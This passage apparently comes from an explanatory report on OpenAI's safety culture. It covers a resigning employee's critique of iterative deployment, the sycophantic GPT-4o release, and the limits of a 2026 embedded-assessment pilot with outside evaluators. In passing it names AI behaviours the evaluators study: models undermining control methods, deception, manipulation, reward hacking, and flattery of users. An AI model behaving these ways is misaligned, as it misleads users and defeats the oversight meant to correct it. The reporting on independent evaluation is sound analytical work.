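Robinson objected mainly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduced these passages from a TechCrunch report. Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow,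 careful planning.

HH is a fairly good example of what he meant. OpenAI viewed this method more favourably in May 2025, writing that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. Both views can be true, depending on how much harm a fault does before users report it.

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and was there for both GPT-4o episodes. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". His account resembles the complaints about the test week in May 2024, even though OpenAI promised more testing time soon after that week. The published quotations do not describe any particular warning that managers overruled, so they are evidence about the pace of work, not about whether OpenAI kept its promise to let behaviour problems block a launch. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations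 firm but said he alone decided to speak out.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He said the company was also improving its monitoring and expanding its work with outside evaluators. By then, OpenAI had paused training on its most advanced models until it had more safeguards, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

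The cancellation of the Astra model supports Pusateri's reply about what OpenAI does once it recognises a danger. It only partly answers Robinson's doubt that people working at such speed would recognise every danger in time.

### Could the new outside assessors report an overruled warning?

OpenAI employees can raise concerns internally through an anonymous 24-hour "Integrity Line", which the company introduced in April 2024, a month before the GPT-4o launch. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible legal or policy violations, and the company may share some of them with the board's audit committee. The line is poorly suited to a tester who thinks a model is too eager to please, because that concern is usually a disagreement about judgement, not an accusation of wrongdoing. OpenAI also distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing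 trade secrets, which limits what a tester can safely tell outsiders.

Outsiders working within the company could now find out about such objections. On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to that.

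Sycophancy and release decisions are not among the four organisations' stated subjects:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
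- **Transluce** will spend six weeks, from early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce comes closest. Manipulation overlaps somewhat with flattery, and a review of OpenAI's tests could find a gap like the missing sycophancy test of April 2025. But finding such a gap would not show whether OpenAI had overruled its testers.

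If the assessors had been at OpenAI in April 2025 under these terms, they would probably not have learned of the testers' doubts about HH, which employees say staff discussed in a Slack channel. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She also said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

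A tester would also have found it difficult to approach the assessors directly. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. A specialist in ChatGPT's tone might not be on the approved list for a study of control and oversight, and someone who wants to report that managers ignored a warning may well be put off if the company has to be told first. According to NPR, OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the list.

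Even if an employee had told Apollo about an overruled warning, the public might not have heard about it. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. An assessor can check a claim about a model by testing the model, but it would struggle to confirm what a tester told a manager without seeing the messages. OpenAI could therefore usually decide whether the warning became public. If it refused to attest, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the findings, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

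Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This rule would cover candidates that are never released, so outsiders might learn little about the models that OpenAI blocked, including GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, although Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

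The better route is probably through the board. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay major releases, and can also take disputes directly to the committee. If an assessor found an overruled objection, the directors could learn of it without relying on management, even if the public did not.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme as voluntary work with credible partners, but judged that it fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. They could make it relevant to cases like HH by letting the assessors read the launch records for a sample of releases, without giving them access to all of Slack. The assessors could then check whether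 any tester had objected, who had responded, and why OpenAI released the model.
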